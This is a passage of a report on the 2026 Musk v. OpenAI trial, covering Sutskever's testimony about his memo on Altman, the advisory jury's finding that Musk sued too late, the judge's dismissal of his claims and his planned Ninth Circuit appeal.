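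Reporters often wrote that Sutskever "confirmed" claims, such as that Altman had undermined executives and pitted them against one another. The memo's first page makes that charge in nearly the same words. Sutskever was probably often agreeing to a lawyer's wording, as he had at the deposition. His agreement shows that he stood by the charge, but it gave jurors little new information about what Altman had done.

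Musk's side used Sutskever to argue that Altman was unfit to run a company that might build AGI. Gonzalez Rogers had limited that argument in advance. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that she repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length. She would not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it either. Sutskever was able to say that Altman's conduct was bad for building safe AGI, but the jury could not explore safety, which seems to have been his main concern.

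Sutskever supported OpenAI's defence more directly when its lawyers questioned him, testifying that Musk had negotiated no special promises in return for his money. OpenAI lawyer William Savitt had told jurors in his opening statement that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit forever. Sutskever said OpenAI had had "reasonable success" with donations, but that a machine on the scale of the human brain would cost far more than they brought in. When Gonzalez Rogers asked how more computing power had helped, he compared the improvement to "the difference between an ant and a cat" and added that there would be no big computer without funding.

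This was damaging to Musk because Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and had taken part in the 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company. Sutskever had a financial reason to help the defendants, but little personal reason to do so. An OpenAI lawyer told the court that he had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the removal, despite attempts to repair the relationship.

His testimony also weakened the argument that Altman must have deceived Musk because he deceived others. Sutskever thought Altman had lied repeatedly at OpenAI, but he did not say that Altman had lied to Musk about keeping it a nonprofit. Savitt later told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that nobody except Musk had testified to false promises in 2017 and 2018. Savitt was describing his own victory, but WIRED's account of Sutskever's testimony is consistent with that claim.

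### The verdict

Gonzalez Rogers had split the trial into two phases, one on liability and another, if necessary, on remedies. The jury was only advisory, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* explains, so the final decision was hers.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years. Musk had claimed that he only realised Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal in late 2022. The defence argued that he had known enough much earlier. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen ended his closing argument with a 2020 post in which Musk complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

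The finding ended Musk's claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury therefore did not have to consider whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

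Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". Eddy told The American Lawyer that OpenAI's timing defence had largely overlapped with its defence on the merits, and that the jury had agreed. But according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), jurors answered only the timing questions on the verdict form. They may have agreed with the rest of OpenAI's case, but the form does not record whether they did.

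### Did the court have to decide whether the memo was true?

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether the memo was true, and neither had to. The case was decided on when Musk knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing with his donations. The memo, written in autumn 2023 about Altman's treatment of executives, could not establish that.

Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury could have reached a verdict without deciding whether the memo's claims were true, because Altman could have lied to Murati about a lawyer's opinion and still kept every commitment to Musk.

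The memo's charges could still have influenced jurors' view of Altman as a witness. Gonzalez Rogers remarked during the trial that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026). But jurors can distrust a witness without deciding whether any particular accusation is true, and these jurors did not publicly explain what they thought of Altman or Sutskever. OpenAI's victory therefore neither clears Altman of the memo's charges nor shows that the jury disbelieved Sutskever.

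### The appeal

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. By 22 May he had asked for permission to bring an interlocutory appeal, which goes ahead before the whole case is over. He needed permission because other parts of the lawsuit were unresolved, including antitrust claims against OpenAI and OpenAI's counterclaims against him. OpenAI opposed the request.

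Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing of the lawsuit was a question of fact, Fortune reported, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also said such appeals were possible only in "a very rare circumstance".

No appeal ruling appears to have come out by early December 2026. On 26 November, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, still described the California case simply as a loss for Musk. The report was mainly about a separate Texas lawsuit, due before a jury in March 2027, in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market.
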